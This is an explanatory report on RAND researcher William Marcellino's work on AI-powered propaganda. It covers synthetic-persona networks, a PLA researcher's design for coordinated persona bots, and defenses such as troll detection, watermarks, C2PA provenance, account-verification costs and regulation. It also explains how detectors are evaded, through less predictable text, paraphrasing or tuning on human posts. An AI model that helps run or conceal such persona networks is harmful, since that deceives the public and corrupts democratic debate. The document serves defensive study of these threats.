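# William Marcellino on defenses against AI-enabled propaganda

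## The threat Marcellino wants defenses to meet

William Marcellino is a linguist and senior behavioral scientist at RAND, a nonprofit American research organization. Since 2023, he and several co-authors have argued that states can use generative AI, software that produces text, pictures or sound on request, to run influence operations through large networks of convincing fake people. An influence operation is an organized effort, often covert and state-run, to shape what a foreign or domestic public thinks or talks about. Marcellino and his co-authors have weighed defenses ranging from software that detects machine-written text to identity checks on social media accounts.

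Marcellino trained as a corpus linguist, who looks for patterns in very large collections of text, and as a sociolinguist, who studies how groups of people talk. According to Poynter's *Bill Marcellino*, he holds a doctorate in rhetoric from Carnegie Mellon University, served in the US Marines as an enlisted rifleman and a tank officer, and develops RAND-Lex, RAND's in-house software for analyzing text. RAND's *What to Expect from AI in 2026* (2026) reports that he has used such tools to identify Russian trolls on social media and to study supporters of ISIS, and that he now directs the development of AI tools at RAND. He is enthusiastic about the technology. In RAND's *AI, ChatGPT, and Language as Technology*, a May 2023 interview, he said the coolest project of his career was a chatbot for enlisted soldiers, which he was trying to make useful while preventing the kind of mischief he had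 enjoyed as a junior Marine.

### Three generations of fakes

Marcellino and four RAND colleagues, including Beauchamp-Mustafaga, set out the danger in *The Rise of Generative AI and the Coming Era of Social Media*, published in September 2023. They drafted it that February and updated it lightly in May, so it describes AI as it stood within about six months of ChatGPT's release. In February, the language models they had in mind could take in two to four pages of text at a time; by May the figure was eight, and reportedly forty for one model. They told readers to prepare for threats that would arrive in months rather than years.

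Marcellino and his coauthors sort social media manipulation into three generations by the technology behind it. Generation 1.0 used ordinary programming. Its bots (accounts that post automatically) posted around the clock, mostly text written by people, and were easy to spot because they could not hold a conversation. Generation 2.0 added early machine learning. Its accounts scraped the internet for material, posted at roughly the hours a person would, and could interact a little with real users. This generation also includes deepfakes, such as the 2022 video in which a fake Volodymyr Zelenskyy told Ukrainian forces to surrender. A careful viewer could usually catch these because the lips lagged behind the words or the skin looked too smooth. Generation 3.0 uses generative AI, which can produce tailored text and pictures in almost any quantity. The same language models may also plan what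 to post and when.

The scheme is a rough history of who did what. Marcellino and his co-authors put Russia's interference in the 2016 US election in generation 2.0, although they also describe the Russian effort as an army of human trolls in St. Petersburg. Still, the scheme isolates what they think changed in 2022.

They credit generative AI with four changes, which they call authenticity, labor replacement, scale at lower cost, and lower detection. All four come from an old trade-off. In generation 2.0, an operator could either hire people to write for convincing accounts or save on wages and get accounts that looked fake. A language model can give another user a relevant answer in the right dialect, with a custom picture attached. It may be recognizable over a long exchange, but it can pass as a person in a short one, so it replaces most of the hired writers. Almost all of a network's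 cost is then in building it, and adding personas costs little. TIME's *The U.S. Isn't Ready for the New Age of AI-Fueled Disinformation* (2023), an opinion article by Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Marcellino, describes a researcher who used widely available tools to build an account for $400 that posted on its own and had invented articles and news outlets to cite.

Networks also become harder to detect when a model writes each post afresh, because earlier networks often exposed themselves by posting the same content repeatedly. Marcellino and colleagues expected an arms race between generators and detectors, with the detectors behind at the time of writing.

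These were forecasts, supported in 2023 mostly by demonstrations. Asked for five tweets from fans of stock-car racing in Southern American English, ChatGPT produced plausible ones without any special preparation. A user could also adapt an existing language model with perhaps a hundred labeled examples for each type of person, or an image model with five to ten pictures. These demonstrations show that producing such content takes little effort, but not that a lack of human labor had been holding operators back. Marcellino and his coauthors write that it is unclear how much human labor had constrained China's efforts.

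### The messenger more than the message

Marcellino and colleagues argue that the leap in AI-enabled propaganda is "in the plausibility of the messenger rather than the message." They regard better forgeries as an incremental gain, although most public worry concerns the message, such as a forged video or a false news story.

They illustrate the threat with an online friend who is really a synthetic persona, a fake person whose posts, pictures and conversation all come from AI. It is one of thousands or even millions. The persona shares your hobby or follows your team, and it posts about last week's game, a restaurant it went to with its spouse, the children on a camping trip, and the dog on the living room rug. It gets the jokes and writes like someone from Pittsburgh or the South. It mentions politics often enough that you know where it stands, but not so often that it seems to have an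 agenda. Having a friend like this wouldn't seem odd, since estimates from the mid-2010s gave the typical American 15 to 20 online friends they had never met in person.

Such personas are used for astroturfing, which Marcellino described in the May 2023 interview with RAND as propaganda built to look like a grassroots campaign. It makes a view look more widely held than it is. He connected it to a habit he thinks people must now unlearn, checking the world with their own eyes. Any effect would come from changing readers' estimates of what everybody else thinks, so no single persona has to win an argument. The 2023 authors expected bot-driven astroturfing to grow dramatically. They thought paid promotion and crudely edited images might fade because generated material would be cheaper, but they were unsure about memes, since a good one may still need a human sense of what is funny.

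Marcellino and his coauthors distinguish content generation (writing the posts) from content delivery (getting them in front of people through accounts and networks). Russian and Chinese actors had run large bot networks for delivery since at least 2012 and 2014, but they lacked enough believable material to post. Now that AI can produce that material, the authors suggest, the supply of fake accounts may become the new limiting factor, and so a place to push back. This is in some tension with their remark that getting fake accounts had never been much of a hurdle for such actors, since a defense aimed at accounts would have to make them harder to get.

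### Li Bicheng's design

Marcellino illustrates the threat with China, chiefly through the work of Li Bicheng, who spent his career at research institutes of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, before becoming a professor at Huaqiao University. In 2016 Li called for a better capacity for "online information deception." In 2019 he published a design with a co-author from Base 311, the PLA's only known unit devoted to influence operations. Li complained that existing bots wrote mechanically, with no regard for personality, occupation or age, so platforms easily found and deleted them. Defense One's *How China could use generative AI to manipulate the globe on Taiwan* adds that they could not answer simple biographical questions about themselves. Li's proposed replacement had five parts. The system would receive orders from a command center along with a reading of current public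 opinion. It would choose a model to write posts on the topic and in the tone ordered, with the traits of a particular character. It would adjust its timing and methods as online opinion shifted, publish in keeping with each persona's habits, and coordinate several of these "intelligent agents." No language model available in 2019 could do the writing well enough. Marcellino and colleagues think generative AI now can, and that it may also help with the timing, publishing and coordination.

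They read this as evidence of intent. They say they had no evidence at the time that Beijing was using generative AI to write and publish social media posts. Their evidence was a series of articles by well-connected military researchers, including a 2018 piece by Base 311 staff that they take to be a how-to guide for Facebook. It advised playing the online friend manually, by joining existing communities, chatting about harmless things without drawing attention, and bringing in politics when the moment was right.

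The inference is reasonable but limited, because armies publish many ideas that they never carry out. Five months after the paper appeared, Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2024), in *Exploring the Implications of Generative AI for Chinese Military Cyber-Enabled Influence Operations*, told a US congressional commission that there was still no direct evidence of the PLA adopting the technology for this purpose, although other Chinese state actors seemed to be starting to use it. He acknowledged that open sources might miss such evidence, that the PLA might be slow, or that it might have decided the technology was not worth pursuing. Politics could be one reason for the PLA to hold back, since even covert Chinese propaganda tends to stick to positions the Communist Party accepts at home, and it is hard to keep a language model's output within them.

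The co-authors spoke more firmly to wider audiences. The opinion article in TIME called Li's work a "harbinger" of a coming flood, and in the RAND interview Marcellino said that actors in China had already stated their plans to use the technology. The research behind the article and interview documents only researchers' proposals for what the military should build. Marcellino later helped write a much longer study of the subject with Smith, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and others, the 183-page *Dr. Li Bicheng or How China Learned to Stop Worrying and Love*.

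Still, language models have an obvious appeal for the PLA, whose researchers routinely complain that they lack staff who know foreign languages and cultures well. The mainland's simplified characters gave away some past operations against Taiwan, where people write traditional ones. A language model tuned on Taiwanese social media would use traditional characters.

### What a defense has to cope with

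Marcellino and colleagues conclude that any defense must assume that generative AI is everywhere and is not regulated globally. Russia could use YaLM 100B, an open-source Russian-language model, and the PLA could use PanGu-Alpha, from the Chinese company Huawei. ChatGPT's safeguards affect neither model. Western models also spread beyond their intended users. Someone posted Meta's LLaMA online days after the company had released it to a limited group, and users in mainland China quickly found ways into ChatGPT although OpenAI did not support access from there. Keeping only the newest systems out of reach would not help much either, because even the original ChatGPT would more than cover the PLA's basic needs, as Beauchamp-Mustafaga told the commission.

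The condition is a good argument that rules for Western models cannot be enough, but it doesn't show that they achieve nothing. State propagandists do sometimes choose Western tools. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) describes Iranian propagandists using Claude, the model made by the American company Anthropic, to draft doctrine for their campaigns. A company can refuse such customers, who then have to settle for another tool. Marcellino and his 2023 coauthors also allow some role for controls on the advanced chips needed to train new models, though they doubt that the United States could keep the chips from every bad actor.

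If the makers of the models cannot be counted on, defenses have to work where the personas meet their audience, on platforms that Western governments and companies can reach. Fact-checking won't do much, because an account that posts about its dog and occasionally gives an opinion may never state a falsehood that anyone could correct. Defenders need to establish whether a real person is behind the account. If they can't, they can try to raise the cost of each fake account so that running a million of them is no longer cheap. Marcellino and his co-authors take as their principle that inauthentic personas should be identified, attributed and removed. They look to both technical measures, such as detection and proof of authenticity, and policy, from platform rules to public education.

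The seriousness of the threat depends on whether the campaigns work, and Marcellino and colleagues say they do not know. They cite research in which manipulation campaigns failed to change strongly held opinions, and a study that found very little influence from pro-Western campaigns that researchers had attributed to the US government. China's efforts around Taiwan's 2020 election had minimal effect on the result, as far as foreign researchers could tell, though they seem to have worsened polarization. But Marcellino and colleagues also note that America's adversaries keep paying for such operations, and so presumably believe they work. That is weak evidence, since Chinese officials may be spending money on ineffective campaigns because they think Xi Jinping wants them to, as Beauchamp-Mustafaga later pointed out. In October 2026 DiResta still treated the effect on public opinion as an open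 question.

Changed opinions may be the wrong thing to measure. Astroturfing aims to change what people think others believe, and someone can keep all their own views while coming to think that most of the country has moved the other way. Introducing an interview with two Clemson University researchers in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Jackson and Hendrix (2026) similarly describe Russian operations as attempts to change what people talk about more than what they believe. Studies that measure only changes in people's own opinions would miss both effects.

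## Detecting fakes and proving what is authentic

Three years before the paper on generative AI, Marcellino helped build a detector for fake accounts run by people. The UK Ministry of Defence commissioned the work, which Marcellino, Cox and colleagues (2020) describe in *Human–machine detection of online-based malign information*. They started with a public set of 2,973,371 tweets from 2,848 accounts run by Russia's Internet Research Agency, the "troll factory" in St. Petersburg. Of these accounts, 775 posed as liberal or conservative Americans around the 2016 presidential election.

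The team also needed data on the real people these trolls had hidden among. They extracted the trolls' characteristic terms and collected matching English-language tweets from 2015 to 2017, which came from about 1.9 million accounts. An algorithm that groups accounts by how often they interact placed about 1.8 million of them in two large communities, one supporting Hillary Clinton and the other Donald Trump. The team treated these accounts as authentic, though they may well have included a few undiscovered trolls.

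The detector used a tweet's stance, the attitude its wording conveys, and ignored its topic. To measure stance, the team used a taxonomy from Carnegie Mellon University that sorts phrases into categories such as first-person language, urgency or negative emotion. It counts both "illegal immigration" and "murder" as public vices. The team cut each account's combined tweets into chunks of about 1,000 words, because stance measures are fairly stable at that length and degrade at 500. They trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each learn from a random part of the data and vote on the answer. A neural network might have scored higher, but with a random forest they could see which features mattered and read samples rich in those features to learn how the trolls worked.

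The model reached an F1 score of 87 percent at telling trolls from real people. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged accounts that are really trolls) with recall (the share of trolls that the model flags). The score fell to 71 percent when the model also had to tell left from right. It correctly classified 74 percent of both right-wing trolls and genuine conservatives, but 69 percent of left-wing trolls and 70 percent of genuine liberals.

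The trolls imitated only the angriest part of each side. Left-wing trolls wrote urgent complaints about racism and police violence. Right-wing trolls complained about immigration and Islamic terrorism but didn't attempt the libertarian style, which focuses on courts and the Constitution. Clinton's supporters wrote more like one another than Trump's did, so the left-wing trolls blended in better. When the model misclassified a genuine liberal, it almost always labeled them a left-wing troll.

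That is encouraging for a pilot, but a platform could not suspend people based on it. The method also relied on a weakness of human trolls that a language model may not share, since a model can write about the Constitution as easily as about immigration.

### Why text gives so little away

By 2023, Marcellino and colleagues thought that all the technical fixes they could foresee in the near term fell short. They did not think the problem was hopeless, since attackers' advantages have historically been temporary, and they suggested that the United States invest in better detection. But they thought the tools then sold to catch students using ChatGPT were very crude. Most of these tools relied on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text.

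To compute it, a model goes through the text and gives each word a probability based on the words before it. For N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a language model assigns four successive words probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, their product is 1/64, and the perplexity of the text is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. This is equivalent to choosing among about 2.8 equally likely words at each step. Language models tend to produce probable words, so a simple detector treats low perplexity as a sign of machine writing.

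People write predictable prose too. A condolence note or a legal notice consists largely of stock phrases, and a careful email by someone writing in a second language may as well. If the four probabilities in such a text are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, perplexity is about 1.2, and the detector will rate this human text as more likely to be machine-written than the first example. A writer or a model can also evade the detector easily, just by being less predictable.

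The problem is worse in short texts because each word has more effect on the score. If the last word of the first example has a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.25, perplexity rises from 2.8 to 6.3. The same change in a 100-word text would raise it by about 3 percent. One nickname or typo in a social media post can therefore determine how a detector classifies it.

Detectors have improved since 2023. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports a small test in which two commercial products, Pangram and GPTZero, made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 texts from recent models, some of them Reddit posts. Such tools can therefore no longer all be called crude. But a detector that wrongly flags 1.5 percent of human texts would still have about a 5 percent chance of making no mistakes on 200 of them, and on a large platform that error rate would affect many people.

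Posts that imitate a particular person are harder to detect. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) used language models to imitate real Reddit and Telegram users' replies, based on those users' past messages. They scored detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random machine-written post as more suspicious than a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Two well-known detectors based on word probabilities scored below 0.7 on these imitations. A classifier trained on the imitations reached 0.97, but none of the team's classifiers did better than 0.72 on single posts from a collection of real AI-powered bots on Twitter. *CrisisFake* (2026) cites research in which training a generator further on human social media posts sharply reduced detectability, and the 2023 RAND authors expected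 propagandists to do that kind of tuning.

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text could not establish whether a post is authentic. Many real people now use AI to translate or polish their posts, and the trolls of 2016 wrote theirs without it.

### From posts to accounts

Marcellino and colleagues therefore shifted attention from the content to the accounts that deliver it. They asked platforms to make it harder for malign actors to open accounts, and to do more to find and remove the inauthentic accounts they already host.

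An account offers more evidence than a single post. When Trokhymovych and colleagues averaged the scores of all of an account's posts, their best AUC on the real bots rose from 0.72 to 0.989, and about 20 posts were enough to reach 0.97. Averaging helps because a weak clue becomes more reliable when it recurs across posts, which is also why the 2020 study used long chunks of each account's writing. Other detectors add pictures, posting times and who interacts with whom. According to the survey *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026), using language models to combine such signals has raised F1 by up to nine percentage points on a standard benchmark.

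These scores probably overstate how well the detectors work. The real bots in that collection had revealed what they were in their own messages, and they predate the current generation of models. Conventional detectors rely on an account's behavior staying much the same, and *TRACE-Bot* (2026) describes a notable drop in their performance against bots that use language models to adapt. Careless operators still help the defense. NATO StratCom COE, a research center on strategic communications, notes that the right prompt can make some bots reveal what they are.

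Even an accurate detector can flag more real people than fakes, because real people far outnumber fakes. Suppose 1 percent of a platform's 1,000,000 accounts are fake, and a detector catches 90 percent of the fakes but wrongly flags 1 percent of the real users. It flags 9,000 of the 10,000 fakes and 9,900 of the 990,000 real people, so more than half of the flagged accounts belong to real people. If only one account in a thousand is fake, the same detector flags about 11 real people for every fake. In the 2020 data, trolls were rarer still, at about one account in 2,500.

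A detector like this is still useful for narrowing a million accounts down to 18,900 that people can investigate. It should not be the only basis for banning an account, and Trokhymovych and colleagues warn against using theirs for automated bans. The investigators would also need evidence beyond the writing, such as signs that many accounts are acting together, because a good synthetic persona will seem human to them too.

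Some companies already combine models with human experts in this way. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* describes a search of X for covert pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts from 2024 to 2026. Precision averaged 86 percent and recall 83 percent, so about one in seven flagged accounts was a mistake. The company left out deep-cover accounts that discuss another country's politics without mentioning Russia, China or Ukraine. The search would therefore exclude an account that chats about stock-car racing and occasionally about a US election, which is the kind that worries Marcellino most.

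### Watermarks, signatures and ledgers

Defenders can also mark what machines produce, or certify what is genuine. The 2023 paper raised both possibilities.

A watermark is a hidden signal that the generator puts into its output. In one common scheme for text, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, with a new division at each step, and the model favors green words. Software with the key then counts them. If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of 200 words should contain about 100 green words and would almost never contain 140. In a post of 20 words, the same proportion is 14, and about 6 percent of unmarked posts would have at least that many, so this is another method that works poorly on short posts. Paraphrasing also weakens the signal, according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), whereas some image watermarks survive more than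 99 percent of common edits. Finding a watermark is good evidence that a particular generator made the file, but many models don't add them, so a missing watermark is only weak evidence that a file wasn't AI-generated.

Provenance is a verifiable record of where a file came from and how it was changed. The leading standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft. A camera that supports it computes a hash of each photo, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data it covers. The camera puts the hash and claims about the device and the time in a manifest, then signs the manifest with a private key. If someone crops the photo in supporting software, the program adds the crop to the edit history, computes a new hash and signs again. A viewer's software can recompute the hash and check the signatures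 against public keys. If everything matches, nobody has changed the protected data since the last signature.

The signature doesn't show that the scene was real, and *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that it doesn't reveal unrecorded edits either. Screenshots and most uploads also strip out credentials, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats a manifest as evidence when it is there and draws no conclusion when it isn't. A watermark can survive the upload and lead back to a fuller record stored elsewhere. A platform could treat missing credentials as suspicious, but *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) notes that this would only work if genuine content carried them too.

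The standard also has security flaws. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues found in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) that attackers could replace timestamps undetected and that approved checking tools sometimes contradicted each other. In one case, a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later one of Adobe's tools still showed the signature as valid, while another company's tool showed it as invalid. Golaszewski and colleagues consider C2PA promising but not ready for journalism or legal evidence, and found that the April 2026 version of the standard fixed none of the problems they had raised.

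Marcellino and colleagues proposed keeping such records on a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers. Each block of entries contains a hash of the previous block, so nobody can change an old entry without being detected. The ledger would serve as a public chain of custody, showing changes to an image or document and making forgeries stand out because they have no trustworthy history. They also suggested recording journalists' reputations on a blockchain so that readers could quickly check a source.

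A ledger would protect the record from tampering by whoever runs the website, and the record would survive if a platform stripped the file's metadata, but a ledger can't ensure that the first entry is true. A compressed copy of a photo also has a different hash from the original, so software would need another way to match the copy to its record. If reputation scores depend on public ratings, a network of fake people could supply those ratings.

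Provenance also fits awkwardly with Marcellino's own account of the threat, in which the messenger matters more than the message. It suits news photos and official documents, where readers want to know the source. But people rarely ask for the edit history of a personal photo, such as a picture of someone's dog, and the operator of a fake persona could use a real photo anyway.

### What the law requires

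Since 2023, governments have begun to require some of this. China has enforced labeling since September 1, 2025. Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reports that AI-generated material there must carry both a visible and a hidden label. Platforms must also verify and preserve the labels, according to AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws.

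In the European Union, the main duties took effect on August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) explains that deepfakes and AI-generated text published on matters of public interest need a clear label. Providers must also mark AI output in a form that software can read. Systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply, according to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In August, Anthropic set out how it would mark text written by Claude, according to Uuk (2026), in *The Watermarking Era*.

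California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on August 2, 2026. It requires companies whose AI generators have more than a million monthly users to put hidden marks in images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool. Large platforms must start detecting and displaying provenance data on January 1, 2027, and camera makers must offer the marks from 2028, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). The act does not cover text, which is most of what a synthetic persona produces.

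These laws will make marks common in the output of mainstream services, which should help against lazy operators but not against those who run an open model privately.

### The objection from distribution

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media*, a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that detection, watermarks and provenance all address the wrong problem. In their view, the hard part of a disinformation campaign has always been getting material into people's feeds, and generative AI does not reduce the cost of doing that. If making content takes up a tenth of a campaign's budget, for example, free content saves only that tenth, and distribution is still the main obstacle.

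One of Kapoor and Narayanan's examples is a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon that briefly moved the stock market in 2023. It was AI-generated, but so badly that the bars of a fence merged into each other, and an old photo of another bombing would have worked as well. It spread because the Twitter account that posted it had a blue check mark and looked like a news organization, and because verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers shared it. Kapoor and Narayanan blame Twitter for making verification cheap and easy. They also cite studies that found no meaningful effect of Russia's 2016 accounts on attitudes, polarization or voting.

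*Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* says of AI-specific fixes such as watermarks and AI detectors, "They won't work, and they solve a non-problem." Bad actors can ignore a voluntary standard and choose a model without a watermark. Images range from lightly retouched to wholly generated, with no obvious place to draw the line. OpenAI's detector missed about three-quarters of AI-written text, and the company later withdrew it. These tools also do harm. A student at the University of California, Davis had panic attacks after a professor's false accusation of cheating, and in one study of provenance labels, people sometimes disbelieved honest media that lacked them. The paper instead recommends strengthening fact-checking and having platforms share digital fingerprints of known fakes, so that a picture exposed on one site can be recognized on others.

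Some of the technical criticism is out of date, since detectors are much better now and provenance has spread to cameras and into law. But the point about distribution has held up well. The typical account that Two Six Technologies studied got one like, share or other reaction for every 3 to 50 posts. Only about 15 pro-Russian accounts a year had tens of thousands of followers.

Marcellino and his co-authors agree with much of this. They also doubted the detectors of 2023 and wanted platforms to concentrate on how propaganda reaches people. But they thought AI might be moving the bottleneck from producing content to distributing it, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan think distribution was always the bottleneck.

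The two pairs of terms also differ in meaning. Marcellino uses "delivery" mainly to mean having accounts, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan use "distribution" to mean getting attention. A million accounts that nobody follows provide delivery but not distribution. Having the accounts may be enough for astroturfing, though, because fake people can fill the replies under a popular post and reach its audience. Accounts also gain followers partly through conversation. If a language model can keep up thousands of friendly conversations, cheaper content makes distribution cheaper too, and the two costs are less separate than they must be for Kapoor and Narayanan's argument to hold. The low engagement figures suggest that known operators have not managed this on X, but they exclude the deep-cover accounts most likely to try it.

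The remedies differ for the same reason. Shared fingerprints would have caught the Pentagon picture the second time someone posted it, but not a persona that writes something new each time and rarely says anything false. Finding that persona requires examining the account and its connections. Kapoor and Narayanan's objection largely does not apply to this defense, because examining accounts works the same way whether a person or a machine wrote the posts.

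## Platform rules, government action and public education

Besides searching for existing fake accounts, Marcellino and his co-authors considered ways to make accounts harder to get, to expose and restrain the governments behind them, and to prepare the public. They offered these as options and did "not recommend any specific solutions as easy choices." Many of the options involve trade-offs between a platform's profits and its integrity, or between free speech and security. Marcellino and his colleagues wanted a public debate about those trade-offs to start before the 2024 elections.

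Their wording still suggests some preferences. They wrote that platforms "should redouble" their efforts against fake accounts and that the Pentagon "must be prepared" for AI propaganda, but only that the United States "could consider" arms control. A few weeks later, in TIME, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Marcellino wrote more firmly that platforms and the government "can and should" act, and named just two steps: platforms should crack down on fake accounts and make new ones harder to open, and the government should consider tightening export controls on AI hardware. They left out identity checks, diplomacy and public education. That November, Marcellino discussed the threat and possible responses for most of an hour on WORT radio, in *AI, Disinformation Campaigns, and a Potential National Security Threat* (2023).

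### The price of an account

Most platforms ask a new user for a phone number and text a code to it. Gray-market vendors defeat this check by running banks of thousands of SIM cards, receiving the codes and passing them to customers. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced an index of daily prices for these codes in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, in the year to July 2025 a code cost an average of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia, but $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan. The worldwide average for an account on X was about $0.10.

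At that price, the codes for a million X accounts would cost about $100,000, if vendors had enough in stock. This supports the remark in the 2023 paper that getting fake accounts had never been very hard. The real cost is somewhat higher because some codes fail. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large provider's codes worked 21 percent of the time and another's more than 90 percent. Many platforms now block cheap virtual numbers, but they struggle to tell a vendor's physical SIM card from an ordinary customer's.

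A simple calculation shows why the price matters. Suppose a campaign costs $100,000 to set up and $0.10 to run each persona, and each persona's account costs v dollars. For N personas,

total cost = $100,000 + N × ($0.10 + v)

If v is $0.10, a thousand personas cost $100,200 and a million cost $300,000, so the operator gets a thousand times as many personas for three times the money. If a strict check raised v to $20, a figure chosen only for illustration, a thousand personas would cost $120,100, about 20 percent more than before, but a million would cost $20.2 million, or 67 times as much. The check would therefore remove most of the cost advantage of running a large campaign.

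A state could still pay. Marcellino and colleagues use an estimate that China's military budget exceeded $290 billion in 2021. But an operator has to buy a new account whenever a platform removes one. If the average fake lasts a month, keeping a million running for a year takes 12 million verifications, or $240 million at $20 each. If each one also needed a different real person's identity, the operator might run out of identities before money. Strict checks are therefore much more effective on a platform that also finds and removes fakes quickly.

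The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules, and they argue that regulating SIM cards would discourage manipulation. In April 2025 Britain became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms. National rules leave a gap because an account registered in one country can post about another's election. After Russia banned registration by third parties, vendors stopped selling Russian verifications but kept selling those for other countries.

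Platforms can help by showing where an account comes from. WhatsApp and Telegram accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so an operator needs local ones. A fake account costs about $1.02 on average on WhatsApp and $0.89 on Telegram. In the month before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 15 percent on WhatsApp and 12 percent on Telegram. The team found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram. X now labels accounts by country, which the researchers support, but many vendors sell ways around such labels. Even if the labels worked, an operator posing as a Pittsburgh resident would only need an American number, which costs 26 cents. The researchers also warn that state actors often use their own closed infrastructure, so market prices would understate or miss their costs.

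### Identity checks and anonymous speech

Marcellino and colleagues suggested a much stricter check, requiring every platform to verify the real person behind each account, much as banks do. They thought this could directly reduce the advantage of scale, because an operator would have to steal, rent or forge an identity for each persona. They also raised the main objection, which is that anonymity protects unpopular speech, such as criticism of the government, and people may say less if a company knows who they are.

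In the United States, the objection is also legal. The First Amendment broadly protects anonymous political speech, and courts have been skeptical of disclosure rules that discourage protected speech, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations*. A supporter of identity checks could answer that a platform need not publish what it verifies. It could let users post under any name, or have an outside service confirm only that each user is a real person with no other account. This would reduce the chilling effect but not remove it, because somebody would still hold a record that a government could demand or a hacker could steal, and a dissident would have to trust that neither would happen.

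Honest users would also bear nearly all the burden. If 1 percent of accounts are fake, a platform has to check 99 real people for each fake, and some of those people will have no suitable documents. A voluntary check would burden them less, because unverified users could still post, though perhaps with less reach. Readers could then take verification into account, but the verification badge has to be reliable, unlike the blue check mark that helped spread the fake Pentagon picture.

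Marcellino and colleagues add that identity checks would mainly protect US-based platforms. They say Russia and China could still manipulate platforms under their own influence, such as TikTok.

### Opening platforms to outside researchers

Marcellino and his 2023 co-authors saw more promise in rules that define platforms' responsibilities and require them to be transparent and give researchers access to data. Outsiders who can see how accounts are connected can find networks that a company missed and check its claims about how many fake accounts it removes.

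The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires much of this. The largest platforms must assess each year how they contribute to systemic risks, including coordinated fake activity, and must give vetted researchers access to data. The United States has no equivalent law, and in October 2025 members of Congress had to write to platforms to ask how common bots were and how the companies worked with federal agencies.

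American law also covers the rest of the problem poorly. The Federal Election Commission declined in 2024 to issue binding rules on AI in campaign messages, and its authority over such messages extends to candidates and their agents but not to foreign states. California and several other states require automated accounts to identify themselves, which a covert operator will not do. In January 2026 the Justice Department created a task force to challenge state AI laws, and in March the White House recommended against any new federal body to regulate AI. Federal policy has therefore moved away from the regulation that Marcellino and his co-authors had in mind.

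### Naming the operator

In 2023, Marcellino and colleagues expected public attribution to become both harder and more important, so they wanted governments and researchers to agree on standards for it early. Showing that a group of accounts is coordinated takes less evidence than showing who runs it, and proving that a government gave the orders takes more still. Marcellino and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had definitively proved a connection between pro-China content and the Chinese government, although researchers, platforms and several governments agreed that there was one. A standard could specify how confident an investigator should be before naming a state, and how much of the evidence to publish.

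Posts written by language models contain fewer clues about who is behind them, so investigators have to rely more on payments, server records and intelligence, which governments are best placed to obtain. In July 2024 the Justice Department disrupted a Kremlin-backed bot farm that used AI to create fake profiles of Americans on X.

Since then, the United States has lost much of its capacity for this work. In 2025 the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and the State Department closed its office for countering foreign information manipulation. By September 2026 the administration had dismantled or reorganized offices that tracked foreign influence and had reduced civilian support for election security, according to *Hegseth orders cyber, intelligence agencies to prioritize election defense* (DiMolfetta, 2026). CBS News' *Trump zeroes in on election security*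 reports that thousands of federal election-security workers were cut. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's September order may restore some of the monitoring. But warnings also have to reach the people who run elections and platforms, and before the midterms, sources told DiMolfetta (2026) that federal cooperation with the states and industry was weakening (*Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*).

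Companies and universities have filled part of the gap. In June 2026 OpenAI disclosed a Chinese operation that had used ChatGPT to write posts for Americans about tariffs, AI policy and data centers. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that researchers at Vanderbilt University obtained leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that seems to be using generative AI for influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. One internal file covered 117 members of the US Congress. Marcellino and colleagues had urged the United States to watch for such evidence, especially in Taiwan, as a sign of Chinese intent. But OpenAI could see the first operation because it used OpenAI's own product, and the second was exposed by a leak, so neither kind of discovery is a dependable substitute for routine government monitoring.

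### Limits on hardware

Marcellino and colleagues thought the chips used to train large models might be easier to control than the models. In TIME, he and Beauchamp-Mustafaga argued for acting early because models become much harder to regulate once they exist.

That argument now counts against hardware limits as a defense against propaganda. Chinese companies have released capable models that anyone can download and run, and export rules cannot undo their release. GoLaxy used one of these models, from DeepSeek, to build its synthetic personas, according to Axios.

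Running a model also takes far less hardware than training one. If a million personas each write five 40-token posts a day (a token is a word or part of one), the model has to produce 200 million tokens a day, or about 2,300 a second. A few powerful servers could probably do that with a medium-sized model, though reading the conversations would add to the work.

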